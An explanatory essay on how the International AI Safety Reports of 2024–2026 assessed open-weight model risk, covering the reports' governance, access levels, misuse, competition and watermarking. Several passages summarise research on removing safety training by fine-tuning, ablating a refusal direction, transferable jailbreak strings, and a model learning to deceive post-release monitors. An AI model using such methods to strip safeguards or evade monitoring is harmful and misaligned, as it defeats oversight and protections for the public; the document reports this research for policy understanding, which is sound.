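# How international scientific AI safety assessments treated open-weight model risk, 2024–2026

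## Who writes these assessments, and what open weights are

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews in which scientists summarize for governments the research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how people might limit that harm. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it since it began in November 2023.

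Some AI developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them. Others publish the model itself as a file, which anyone can copy, alter and run without asking. These published models are called open-weight models. They let universities and small firms, but also criminals, build on work they could not afford to repeat. Experts have disagreed for years about how much danger this adds, so it helps to know who wrote the international assessments and under what rules.

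### From Bletchley Park to a series of reports

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The countries there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set the main terms. Bengio's report would summarise existing research rather than produce new research, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. A panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and other partner countries would advise the authors, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

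*The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* says Bengio's series was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but Bengio's series has no such step.

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as Chair, appoints the writing group and senior advisers, decides the scope, and has the final say on the content, including its wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments nominate, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The reports must state clearly where experts agree, and explain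 where and why they disagree. Because the field moves fast, the reports may also use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed.

Governments chose different kinds of representatives. The United States sent a Department of Commerce official, China sent a researcher from its Academy of Sciences, and Japan sent a Sony executive. The European Union and the United Nations had seats from the start, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined for the 2025 edition.

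The headline numbers of experts include panel members and senior advisers as well as writers. The Interim Report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), counts 75 contributors. Its list of names has 32 panel members and 26 senior advisers, which leaves 17 people who organised and drafted the text. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025; hereafter the 2025 Report), counts 96 contributors. The second edition, the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gives a figure of more than 100, with a writing team of over 30.

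Two short supplements, the Key Updates, appeared between the two full editions. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report, First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio explains that the field changes too quickly for one publication a year. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They did so partly to complement the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, according to the United Nations.

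### What standing the texts have

No government endorses the contents of the reports, and every edition carries a disclaimer saying so. The disclaimer also covers the individual writers and Bengio, who nonetheless bears ultimate responsibility for the text. The independent experts have "full discretion" over the content. From October 2025, the front matter adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy. A sentence about open-weight models in the 2026 Report is therefore the judgement of a writing team that has heard comments from some thirty governments. Those governments have not adopted it as their position, although newspapers sometimes describe the reports as if they had.

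Government and industry were both involved in producing the reports, so the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the first full edition, slightly overstates the case when it rules out any influence by either on the content. A British secretariat ran the process jointly with Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, and Britain has agreed to keep providing it until the series finds a permanent international home. Companies reviewed the drafts. Bengio's acknowledgements for 2025 list Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, and Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. OpenAI joined the reviewers for 2026. Firms with financial interests on either side of the open-weight question could therefore comment, and the writers chose which comments to accept.

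Perhaps the more serious reservation is that so much authority rests with one person, Bengio. He has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and other eminent researchers think such warnings absurd. The main checks on him are the duty to record disagreement and the right of panel members to have theirs printed. These checks also make the reports useful in a way that a negotiated text might not be, since nobody has to weaken a finding until every government can accept it.

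### The missing American nominee

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both list an American on the panel, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025, the UK government's public list of panel members, titled *International AI Safety Report*, still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The two Key Updates that autumn give the number of countries as 30. The 2026 Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists 29, omitting only the United States.

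Bengio confirmed the absence of the United States when the report came out in February 2026. He said it had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He did not say why, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The United States may have disliked something in the text. Its refusal may also have been part of a general retreat from international commitments, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization weeks earlier.

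A speech later that month is consistent with the second explanation but does not prove it. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as The Telegraph India reported in *We reject global AI governance*. But he was not speaking about the report, and a literature review that recommends no policy is hardly governance. The practical loss is modest because a nominee never had a veto. Still, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no longer lends its name to the report.

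### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A general-purpose AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's words into numbers and passes them through many layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. For inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The final layer produces a score for each possible next piece of text. Training makes small adjustments to the weights until the scores are good.

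Models can have trillions of these numbers, and even their developers still don't understand most of their inner workings, as Bengio points out in the Interim Report. Nobody can find the passage on nerve agents in the file and delete it. But anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further help from the developer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, but it can also unexpectedly change how the model behaves on tasks unrelated to the new data. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code afterwards gave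 malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. Bengio and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together let less through than any single slice. During training, developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. When they build it into a product, they add filters that check its inputs and outputs. After release, they monitor how people use it. The last layer is society's ability to withstand the harm that gets past the others.

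A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them. The filters are separate programs, which in a commercial chatbot run on the company's servers, and monitoring works only if somebody can see the traffic. A person who downloads the model can therefore run it without these other safeguards, and can then remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Open-weight is not the same as open source

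A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights, even if the licence is strict and the developer keeps the training data and the code secret. "Open source" comes from ordinary software, where it means that a licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the code that programmers wrote. It is less clear what such a licence must cover for an AI model. Some people accept a free licence on the weights and the code that runs them. Others insist on the training data as well, because without it an outsider can use the model but can hardly study how training shaped it.

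Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is open-weight by any definition. Its licence bars certain uses and requires the very largest companies to request separate permission, so it does not meet the usual definition of open source. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions, but did not publish the training data, so people disagree about whether R1 is open source.

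For studying misuse, it is more useful to ask who can access the weights than what the licence allows, because a licence will not deter someone who intends to commit a crime.

### Seven levels of access

The reports divide models into seven levels of openness, from secret to completely public. The table gives a well-known example of each.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
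| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the developer keeps the model in-house | Flamingo, an image-and-text model from DeepMind |
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's own app or website | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Also train a customised version on the developer's servers | GPT-4o, from OpenAI |
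| Open weights | Download the weights, run them and change them | Llama 3, from Meta |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also examine how the developers made the model, under a licence that forbids some uses | BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience |
| Fully open | All of this, with no restrictions on use | GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI |

The first four rows are closed models, meaning the developer keeps the weights and outsiders reach the model, if at all, through an app or an interface. The last three are open-weight. The steps between rows are not equally large. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o sends training examples to OpenAI, which can inspect them, reject them and close the account, so letting outsiders modify a model does not by itself take control away from the developer, but giving them the weights does. The step from Llama 3 to GPT-NeoX changes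 a good deal for a researcher who wants to examine the training data, but rather little for a person who wants to do harm.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, but a user discovers that it will comply if asked to write the explanation as dialogue in a play. If the company hosts the model, it may notice the pattern in its logs. It can block the account, add a filter for such requests and retrain the model, and the next day every user has the repaired version, whether they want it or not. If the flaw is bad enough, the company can switch the model off.

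Suppose the company had published the weights a month earlier. It would have no logs, because people run their copies on their own machines. It could delete the original from its website and publish a corrected version, but the old file would still be on thousands of hard disks, and the users most interested in the flaw would have the least reason to replace it. Bengio and colleagues report a real case from image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

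Hosted models are also vulnerable. Attackers who get ten tries at a leading model still get past its safeguards about half the time, according to developers' figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, but the developer of a hosted model can respond after a failure. The permanence of an open-weight release also benefits legitimate users. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can take the model away. The harm from an irrevocable release also depends on what the model offers beyond other available tools, so the assessments came to judge releases by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

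### The documents in order

- **November 2023:** the Bletchley Park statement, which commissions the report and names Bengio as Chair.
- **February 2024:** the principles and procedures, which give the Chair the final say.
- **May 2024:** the Interim Report, by 75 experts, for the summit in Seoul.
- **January 2025:** the 2025 Report, by 96 experts, for the summit in Paris; the first with a chapter on open-weight models.
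- **May 2025:** the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a separate document that came out of a conference in Singapore that April.
- **October 2025:** the First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk.
- **November 2025:** the Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management.
- **February 2026:** the 2026 Report, by more than 100 experts, for the summit in Delhi.
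- **July 2026:** the first report of the United Nations panel, which informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

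## May 2024: open models in the Interim Report

The Interim Report has no section on open models. It mentions them in three of its six chapters, usually for a sentence or two, and its longest discussion is part of one paragraph near the end of the chapter on risks. It says in one place that it will not discuss the pros and cons in detail, and in another that it does not assess the overall effect. The paragraph in the risks chapter still raises several points that the later editions debate at length, and its references show which research the report relied on.

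### What "open-source" meant

Chapter 2 of the Interim Report describes how developers build and release general-purpose AI. It distinguishes two kinds of public release. The public can use a closed-source system only through a limited interface. With an open-source system, people get "the entire system, including all of the model parameters", meaning the weights. The report gives GPT-4 as an example of a closed-source system and Llama 3 as an example of an open-source one.

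Llama 3 does not meet that definition, because Meta published the weights but not the training data. The Interim Report never uses the word "open-weight", and its glossary has no entry for open-weight or open-source models. Nearly everything it says about open-source models applies to open-weight models in general. The loose wording matters mainly for research. The report partly acknowledges this in chapter 3, where it notes that even the developers of open-source models rarely disclose in full how they built them.

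The Interim Report's scope may explain why it covers open models so briefly. It concentrated on AI at least as capable as the best of the day, and named GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. In early 2024, most models at that level, including these three, could not be downloaded. The team also had only about six months, and Bengio acknowledges in his closing note that this left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He promises more on the global divide in AI and on the environment, but does not mention openness.

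### Access for researchers, and the silence on misuse

The Interim Report's first argument for open models concerns access. Chapter 3 distinguishes black-box access, which lets outsiders send a model questions and read its answers, from white-box access, which also lets them examine its weights. Without white-box access, researchers struggle to attack a model systematically, interpret its inner workings or fine-tune it. With only a chat window, for example, they cannot test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. According to the report, AI researchers have historically benefited from open-source methods, models and data, but companies increasingly keep their best systems private.

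The Interim Report also describes "structured access", in which independent researchers and auditors would work with the full model in a secure environment designed to prevent leaks, and the developer would not publish the code or the weights. If this worked well, it would weaken one of the better arguments for open release, which is that it lets outsiders study the model. In 2024 structured access was mostly a proposal, and the report says elsewhere that companies often deny auditors the access they need. Structured access also would not help a small firm that wants to build a product on the model.

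The sections on misuse hardly discuss openness. The closest they come is a remark that specialised biology tools, such as programs that design proteins, are often widely available, which makes it hard to build in meaningful safeguards. The sections on fake content, disinformation and cyberattacks do not discuss open models. That includes the passage on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the case of open-weight misuse that the 2026 Report later documented.

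The Interim Report's findings on misuse in general were fairly reassuring. It found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and the few early studies of biological uplift gave no clear sign that models helped more than the internet did. Open models were weaker than the best models of the time, so they presumably added even less to these risks, though the report did not draw that inference. It may not hold, because a weaker model without safeguards can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

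### Two papers behind one paragraph

Chapter 4 ends with "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make several risks worse at once. One of them is how quickly software spreads. A new fault or harmful capability can have worldwide and sometimes irreversible effects. The paragraph on this factor covers both open and closed models. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, so a flaw in a hosted model can also spread quickly.

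The paragraph bases its claims about openness on two papers, both less than a year old at the time. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the risks and benefits of publishing the most capable models. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Here the term means the same as general-purpose AI.) Many of the researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. They accepted that openness had served software and most AI development well, but argued that some models likely to arrive soon could be so dangerous that developers should not release the weights, at least at first. They also argued that a developer may be able to achieve some of the aims of openness, such as outside scrutiny and a wider say over the technology, without publishing anything. Structured access,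 described in chapter 3, is one way to do this.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to establish how much risk open models added to existing technologies. They thought researchers had been talking past each other because each study covered a different part of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed a six-step framework for measuring this marginal risk, which they judged to be low in some cases. They also concluded, with some caveats, that open models help innovation, competition and transparency and spread decision-making power.

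*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, also summarises the paper as finding the evidence lacking in many cases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same complaint, stating that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with the tools people already have.

The two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. Seger and colleagues worried mainly about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues examined the existing evidence. A person could accept both that the case against the open models of 2024 was weak and that a future model might be too dangerous to publish. It is harder to decide what to do while evidence is lacking, because weak evidence of harm does not show that a release is safe, but it is also a poor basis for forbidding something with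 known benefits.

The Interim Report cites both, Seger and colleagues twice and Kapoor and colleagues three times:

| Claim in the Interim Report | Work cited |
|---|---|
| Once a model is out, there is no practical way to withdraw it if it proves faulty or dangerous | Seger and colleagues |
| Far more people, and more varied people, can look for its faults | Kapoor and colleagues |
| If one version has a flaw, customised versions may not share it | Kapoor and colleagues |
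| Neither repairs nor customising can prevent deliberate misuse | Seger and colleagues |
| The risk of deliberate misuse depends on what the model adds to closed models and to technologies such as internet search | Kapoor and colleagues |

Seger and colleagues' claims need little evidence about actual misuse, because they follow from how downloaded files work. The claims about faults are less certain. The Interim Report notes elsewhere that ordinary users were the first to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. Those users needed no access to the weights. Wide use alone therefore turns up many faults, and publishing the weights helps mainly with those that only white-box methods can find. Customised versions may escape a flaw in the original, but they could just as well inherit it, because they start from the same weights.

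The last claim in the table, the idea of marginal risk, has lasted the longest. The other claims describe what happens after any release, whereas marginal risk is about whether a particular release adds risk.

Two of the sixteen people in the writing group, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, co-wrote the Kapoor paper, as did four of the senior advisers, Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Dawn Song. No one who wrote the Seger paper was among the writers or advisers, though their institute is among those thanked for support and comments. Despite this imbalance, the paragraph does not visibly lean towards openness. The writers set out the advantages of having many people inspect a model and many versions of it, but immediately add that neither stops a person who means harm.

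### What the writers left out

The benefits in that paragraph concern only faults. They leave out competition and the spread of power, which Kapoor and colleagues had listed. Chapter 4 has sections on the global AI divide and market concentration, but neither mentions open models. The section on market concentration warns that if banks and hospitals depend on a few systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. The Interim Report's reasoning a few pages later suggests that customised open models might reduce that danger, but the report does not make the connection. It says at the outset that it does not try to assess benefits comprehensively.

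Chapter 5, on technical ways to reduce risk, also does not discuss open models. Many of its measures, such as input and output filters, monitoring and secure interfaces, depend on someone responsible running the system. An exception is "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from the model's weights, ideally so that it stays out even after a small amount of fine-tuning. The Interim Report says that unlearning methods often fail to do this robustly. The chapter is describing tamper resistance here, but it does not use the term or mention that this property matters most for models anyone can fine-tune.

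The Interim Report also finds, in chapter 2, that cheap improvements after training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it software tools, can raise its test score by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase. It notes that people with few resources could therefore make leading models more capable. This means that tests before release may understate what a downloadable model will eventually do, and nobody can take the model back when that becomes clear.

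The Interim Report's glossary includes leaks of a model's code and weights among the things AI security should prevent. Publicly available weights therefore count as a security failure if they were stolen and as a form of deployment if the developer released them, although the potential for misuse is much the same in both cases.

### Which disagreements were about openness

The Interim Report says explicitly only once that the question of openness was unsettled. After defining the terms in chapter 2, it says that open-source models have advantages and disadvantages for reducing risk, and that scientists are still discussing them. It does not say who holds which view or what evidence might settle the matter. The paragraph in chapter 4 records no disagreement, though it sets claims from two rather different papers side by side.

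The report records much disagreement on other subjects. Experts expected progress to be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Some thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but grave enough to deserve attention. The report printed objections from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the tone excessively negative and wanted more on social impacts and human rights, but did not mention open models.

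The dispute over the pace of progress bears indirectly on openness. Someone who expects next year's models to resemble this year's can reasonably publish the weights and see what happens, while someone who expects a sudden leap has more reason to hold back, because a release is permanent. But the Interim Report does not make this argument, and a reader who cites its general disagreements as a split over open weights is adding to the text.

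### The American report of July 2024

Two months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had to answer the question that Bengio's team had left open. An executive order from President Biden had called for a public consultation and a report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and on suitable policies for them. The term means powerful general-purpose models that could also be used for seriously dangerous purposes. NTIA (2024) invited comments that February and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July, six months before the 2025 Report, which drew on the same debate.

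NTIA based its chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on the factors named in the executive order, the public comments and existing research, and ran no experiments of its own. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the agency considered the risks specific to open weights and set aside those of AI in general. The agency weighed security concerns and misuse against innovation, transparency and reproducible research, and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights.

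The NTIA reached that conclusion because it knew too little. Officials could not easily predict from current evidence what open models would be able to do or how they would affect society. Even with perfect predictions, they wrote, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). They admitted that they offered "relatively little insight" into future models. Kapoor and colleagues had found something similar in March, but the NTIA added a policy. It put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, and it did not declare open models safe.

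It paired this with a three-step plan to monitor them. First, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would collect evidence by encouraging standards and transparency, supporting research and developing risk portfolios. Second, it would evaluate the evidence. According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, officials would track how long open models take to acquire the abilities of leading closed ones, develop benchmarks that could trigger action, and keep enough technical, legal and social-science expertise in government to judge the results. Third, if the evidence warranted it, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

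Tracking the delay, or capability gap, between closed and open models is the cleverest part of the plan. If open models reach a given ability a year after closed ones, officials can test the closed model first to see whether it gives real help with, say, a pathogen. They can then decide about open releases before anybody publishes comparable weights. This partly addresses the concern of Seger and colleagues that nobody can undo a release. But it works only if closed developers let officials test their models and the gap is long enough for a government to run the tests and act on the results. A restriction that came too late would apply to the next model but would not remove existing copies.

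## January 2025: the chapter on open weights

The UK government published the 2025 Report on 29 January, eight months after the Interim Report. Open models now had their own chapter, section 2.4, at the end of the part on risks. The 2025 Report distinguished open-weight from open source models, which the Interim Report had not done. It considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, which excluded DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

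The 2025 Report leaves the benefits of AI outside its scope, but this chapter discusses them because keeping a model closed also has drawbacks. The report notes that people need the training data, code and documentation to get the full benefit of openness, whereas many of the risks come with the weights alone. This implies, though the report does not say so, that a company that publishes only weights creates many of the risks while delivering only part of the benefit.

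### Access, adaptation and scrutiny

The first benefit is that people can use a model they could not afford to train. Training Google's Gemini took an estimated $191 million of computing power, and the chapter cites a projection that the most expensive single model will cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. In 2023, Seger and colleagues had put the figure for leading models at $10–100 million. Most companies and universities, and many states, cannot afford this.

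Gemini is a closed model, so its training cost shows what a newcomer would have to spend to compete with the leading developers, not what someone saves by downloading Llama. A chart elsewhere in the 2025 Report puts the training cost of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at about $4 million. People who download a large model also need expensive chips to run it. The report lists computing infrastructure among the things people need to benefit from openness, and its chapter on the global AI divide says that most poorer countries have far less of it.

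The second benefit is that users can adapt the model. Speakers of a minority language can fine-tune a downloaded model on texts in that language, even if the developer sees no profit in it. Others can specialise a model in legal documents, medical notes or fiction. Customers of some closed models can fine-tune them too, but only in the ways the company offers and for as long as it offers them.

The third benefit is scrutiny. Open weights let many more people look for faults and work on fixes, which, according to the chapter, should make AI safer as well as more useful.

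The paragraph on these benefits has only two citations, both for the cost of training. Its claims about languages and scrutiny are plausible, but it gives no count of the faults outsiders have found in open models or the languages fine-tuning has been used to support. A later passage on scrutiny cites an article from the American cybersecurity agency on the lessons of open source software.

### Misuse that the developer cannot see

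Open weights let people who could never have built a model adapt one. That produces the first benefit, but also the risk of misuse, because some of these people want to do harm. The International AI Safety Report lists chemical weapons, cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and political fake news as examples, and adds that the developer can neither monitor nor stop what these people do.

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) cheaply removed the safety training from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Some of the same researchers then did the same to the 70-billion-weight version by training a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

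In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed how to remove most of a model's refusals without further training. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. They found that harmful requests push these arrows in one direction, and that this push triggers the refusal. If h is the arrow and r is an arrow of length one in the refusal direction, replacing h with h − (h·r)r removes the push, and the model mostly stops refusing. Making this change requires access to the model's internals, but someone who has made it can upload the modified model for others to use without that skill.

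Open weights can also make closed models less safe, so a company cannot fully protect its model by keeping the weights secret. The chapter cites *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of apparent gibberish that make a chatbot comply when a user adds them to a forbidden request. They reported that the same strings often worked on closed models too.

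Some developers try to prevent misuse through their licences. Responsible AI Licenses, for example, forbid a list of harmful uses. The chapter's writers think the prospect of being sued may deter some people, while others will ignore the terms.

All these experiments measure how easily safeguards can be removed, not how much harm people do afterwards. To assess that harm, the chapter uses marginal risk, which it says was by then widely accepted as the right measure.

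### Flaws and copies

The 2025 Report divides the risks of open release into malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws, as Seger and colleagues had done earlier. Unresolved flaws can cause harm even when no one intends it. For example, a firm might build a tool for screening job applications on an open-weight model that turns out to be biased against older applicants. The model's developer can publish a corrected version, but the firm may not hear of it, or may not want to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing.

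The chapter gives two other examples of flaws that might spread this way. A model may be vulnerable to attacks like those of Zou and colleagues, or it may have learned to "beat the test" and so deceive the systems that monitor it after release. The chapter notes that more people can examine an open model, but says this scrutiny helps to correct flaws "in future releases", which does little for products already built on the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the distinctive risks of open weights are the same two dangers.

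The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and the International AI Safety Report says this is enough to stop many casual users. It cites the page of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face blocked access to that model. A determined person can still get a copy of a removed model from somebody who has one.

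The International AI Safety Report points out that even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. Its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the largest sticks hold a terabyte or more. Running the model requires several expensive chips working together, so far more people can copy it than can run it at full size.

Closed weights can also leak. Meta initially gave its original LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights leaked within about a week, according to Seger and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked shortly before its official release. The writers therefore advise developers of closed models to take the same precautions as developers who publish their weights, from the choice of training data to a procedure for telling users about newly found flaws.

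### The dispute over market concentration

The 2025 Report calls the effect of open release on competition a "key evidence gap". Elsewhere it describes a market that a few companies dominate. Training is expensive, but a large company can spread the expense over more customers, whose data help it train the next model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control 67% of cloud computing, which smaller AI firms have to rent.

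Kapoor and colleagues had listed reduced market concentration among the benefits of open models. In the short term, open models let more firms enter the market and offer a wider range of products. For example, a start-up that wants to sell software for checking contracts can download a model, fine-tune it and put it into its product. If the licence is open source, the start-up needs nobody's permission. It pays no fee per request to a company that might launch a rival product, and that company cannot cut it off.

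The opposing argument is that Meta gains influence over the direction of later work in the longer term, as more firms build on Llama and their tools and engineers' habits come to fit it. Outsiders improve the model at their own expense, and Meta can put the improvements into its products for free. It can also recruit engineers who already know its technology. The sources cited for these mechanisms are a 2021 Brookings article and *Open for Business* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker.

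Widder, West and Whittaker accept that many contributors to open AI sincerely want to widen access, but argue that some large companies use the language of openness to entrench their dominance. They also argue that companies promote their openness to strengthen their position as governments take more interest in regulating AI, a political mechanism that the 2025 Report leaves out. The economic part of their argument has a precedent in the internet, where, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the big technology companies grew on open standards and then built a closed layer on top.

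Both accounts could be right, because a free model may help many small firms compete with one another while leaving them all dependent on the company that made it. According to the International AI Safety Report, open release is more likely to increase competition among firms that make applications, but its effect on competition among firms that train the underlying models is unclear.

The second level is uncertain because a free model can both help and hurt competition. It puts pressure on the prices of closed models and gives rivals something to start from, but it also makes life harder for a newcomer that has to charge for its model, when a company such as Meta can fund a free one from advertising revenue. The chapter adds that the effect will depend on the licence and on the size of the gap between competitors. It does not explain why the gap matters. Presumably a free model that is nearly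 as good as the best forces the leaders to respond, while a much weaker one takes few of their customers.

The case against openness also requires showing that the market would be less concentrated if Meta kept its weights closed, not just that Meta gains from publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the opposite possibility, that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. Power also involves more than market share. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says one benefit of open weights is that more countries and organisations can develop, evaluate and govern AI. A government that runs Llama on its own computers gains some independence even if Llama's market share grows.

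### The European estimate

The chapter's only figure for the economic benefit of openness comes from ordinary software. It reports that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open source software in 2018, with an estimated economic impact of €65–95 billion. It suggests that open-weight AI released under an open source licence might have a similar impact.

The figure comes from a study for the European Commission by Blind, Böhm and colleagues, *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (2021). To estimate the investment, they counted at least 260,000 people in the EU who contributed to projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and more than 30 million changes by these contributors. They estimated that this work would occupy about 16,000 people full time, according to OpenForum Europe's *The Impact of Open Source on the EU Economy*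 (2022). At average European staff costs of roughly €62,500 each, that comes to €1 billion. To estimate the effect, they compared member states' GDP over time with the amount of open source activity.

Dividing the second number by the first suggests that every euro returned 65 to 95. Blind and colleagues give much lower ratios. Over the whole period up to 2018, they estimate slightly more than ten euros of benefit for each euro of cost, and slightly more than four once they include hardware and other capital. The 2025 Report does not mention these ratios, but the study's abstract and the European Commission's press release, *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), also put the two large numbers side by side.

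Even a fourfold return would be excellent, but it may not carry over to AI. Much of the value of open source software comes from many people improving the same code, since a programmer can correct one line and share the fix. Nobody can correct a model's weights line by line, and groups that fine-tune the same model differently cannot easily combine their work. The study also valued the working hours of thousands of contributors, whereas most of a model's cost is one company's large computing bill.

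The chapter's comparison covers only models under an open source licence, and so excludes Llama, the chapter's main example of an open-weight model. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West object more generally that people often misapply ideas from open source software to AI.

Blind and colleagues were cautious about extending their result to open source hardware (physical devices with published designs). They expected public spending on it to bring more speculative and probably narrower returns, partly because hardware start-ups often cost more to fund and have a smaller market. AI models have a large market, but they are also expensive to fund.

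Their study also offers some support for the other side of the dispute over competition. In the EU, employees of small and very small businesses were the most likely to contribute code. In the United States, most contributions came from large technology companies, which had built successful businesses on code that was free to everyone. Open source software therefore seems to have produced large benefits without preventing a few companies from becoming dominant.

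### Watermarks and limits on fine-tuning

The International AI Safety Report warns governments that some rules cannot work for open-weight models. One example is a requirement that AI-generated content carry a permanent watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise the content.

In one common method for text, the company's software secretly divides the vocabulary into green and red words before it chooses each word, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words. Ordinary text of n words contains about n/2 green words, with a standard deviation of (√n)/2. For 200 words, that is about 100, give or take 7. A 200-word text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens by chance.

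A company that hosts its model applies the watermarking rule favouring "green" words on its own servers, where users cannot switch it off. Somebody who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and leave the rule out. The developer could instead train the model to favour green words without the rule, but further training can undo that. The chapter therefore describes robust watermarks for open-weight models as currently infeasible.

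A government could still require developers to include a watermark when they release a model. The watermark would catch people who do not bother to remove it, but the government could not ensure that it stays. Closed models do not solve the problem either, since the 2025 Report says elsewhere that moderately skilled people can usually get around watermarks, for instance by rewording the text. Governments that rely on watermarks to identify fake content will miss a good deal of it, whether the models are open or closed.

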